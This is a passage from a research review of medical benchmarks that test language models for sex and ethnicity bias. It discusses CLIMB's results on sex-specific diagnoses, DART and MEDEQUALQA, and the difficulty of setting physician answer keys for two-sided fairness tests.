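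Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found the same tendency when they asked models only whether a question required recognising group differences. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 89% of the questions, though "yes" was correct for only about half. A small model may therefore ignore group differences when it answers a question but classify them as relevant when asked directly.

A medical version of the two-step prompt would need different wording, because a pregnancy test before a CT scan has nothing to do with helping the least advantaged. It could ask whether the patient's sex changes the best answer. Liu and colleagues asked something similar, and some models' judgements varied with the gender of the doctor they were playing. Medicine also depends more on facts. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual sets because they could not tell missing awareness from missing knowledge there.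 A model that has never learned about the HLA-B variant cannot order the right test before carbamazepine, even if it considers the patient's ancestry.

### CLIMB separates sex-specific from sex-neutral cases

In *CLIMB*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) built a clinical test that reports results for sex-specific and sex-neutral diagnoses separately. They used official US diagnosis codes, which mark 3,116 diagnoses as female-only and 529 as male-only. They tested 13 models from the Mistral and Llama families, some with extra medical training.

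One experiment gave a model the name of a diagnosis, followed by "is related to the name:", and measured how likely it was to continue with common female or male names. For a female-only diagnosis, the model counted as correct if it gave the female names a higher likelihood on average.

| Model | Correct on female-only diagnoses | Correct on male-only diagnoses | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
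| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 94% | 14% | 54% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 80% | 3% | 42% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 7B | 63% | 53% | 58% |

Llama 2 Chat 13B would look excellent if tested only on female-only diagnoses, but it also rated female names as more likely for most male-only diagnoses. None of the 13 models averaged more than 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Some models may score poorly because they rate one sex's names as more likely in any sentence, rather than because they lack information about who can have prostate cancer. Comparing each diagnosis with a neutral word would help separate these explanations.

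The other experiment used 199 real hospital admissions of White men and rewrote each patient as a woman. The researchers then measured the change in recall, the share of the patient's recorded diagnoses that the model listed. They expected recall to stay the same in sex-neutral cases and to fall in the roughly 47 cases with a male-only diagnosis, because a model should not give that diagnosis to a woman.

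The models did not follow this pattern. Recall fell in the sex-neutral cases for 11 of the 13 models, and only five models lost more recall in the sex-specific cases than in the neutral ones. Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B lost 3.9 percentage points in neutral cases and 1.5 in sex-specific ones. If the researchers had not separated the two kinds of cases, its average loss could have looked like a proper response to male-only diagnoses. However, the overall changes were not statistically significant. OpenBioLLM's recall started at only about 5% and fell almost to zero whether the researchers changed the patient's sex or ethnicity, which looks more like a technical failure than prejudice.

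A fall in recall is also weak evidence of good reasoning. If the notes still describe an enlarged prostate, a model that keeps the diagnosis may have read them correctly, since the patient could be a transgender woman. A better test would have a new answer key for the altered patient. The sex-neutral category is also broad enough to include diseases such as lupus, where the patient's sex can properly affect an uncertain diagnosis. The researchers left ethnicity-specific diagnoses to future work because they saw no reliable way to list them without using stereotypes.

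### Newer medical tests are still mostly one-sided

*MEDEQUALQA* rewards a model only for consistency. Purkayastha and colleagues come closer to rewarding different treatment of groups, since they also score how well a model can edit a case to make another answer correct. But they never reward a model for changing its answer because of a demographic label.

*DART* includes both kinds of question in a small medical set. Pan and colleagues trained models to judge when group differences matter, then tested one on 280 open-ended questions, 70 of them about medical advice. The share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 40% to 78% overall, and by at least 32 percentage points in medicine. However, GPT-4 graded the responses, and no clinicians checked its grades.

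Their work also shows why a test should examine the model's reasons. After the first round of training, a model correctly answered that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but explained that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A medical model could likewise order an arterial blood sample for a Black patient, which may be right because of the pulse oximeter's error, but justify it with a false claim about Black people's lungs. A score based only on the answer would count this as a success.

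### Who would write the answer key?

A relevance filter requires experts to decide only whether the answer changes, but a two-sided test also requires them to decide what it changes to. One option is to leave out borderline pairs. Wang and colleagues similarly skip groups that are over-represented by between 5% and 10% in their questions about occupations. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the uncertain cases in which bias has most room to affect a decision.

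Physicians could also set the answer key by majority vote. Gourabathina and colleagues asked three physicians about each version of a case and never showed the same physician two versions. They set aside cases where the majority answer changed between versions. Some of these might be cases a two-sided test needs, where the best answer does differ, but others would reflect chance disagreement between panels. If each physician independently gives the best answer 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time, and two such panels will disagree on about 5% of identical cases. Having a second panel judge the unaltered version would show how many changes to expect by chance.

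Consulting more physicians would not settle a dispute about values, such as how to weigh lives saved by PSA screening against unnecessary treatment. Wang and colleagues let users choose the sets whose values they accept, and advise against averaging results across sets. A medical test could similarly have a separate, dated answer key for each guideline.

Where no guideline applies, a test could report how many physicians would treat the two patients differently, as long as each physician gives a medical reason. Physicians and health equity experts disagree about when ideal answers should differ, and physicians' habits can be biased. If most physicians on a panel would give a Black patient less pain relief for the same fracture, their agreement would not make that the correct answer.
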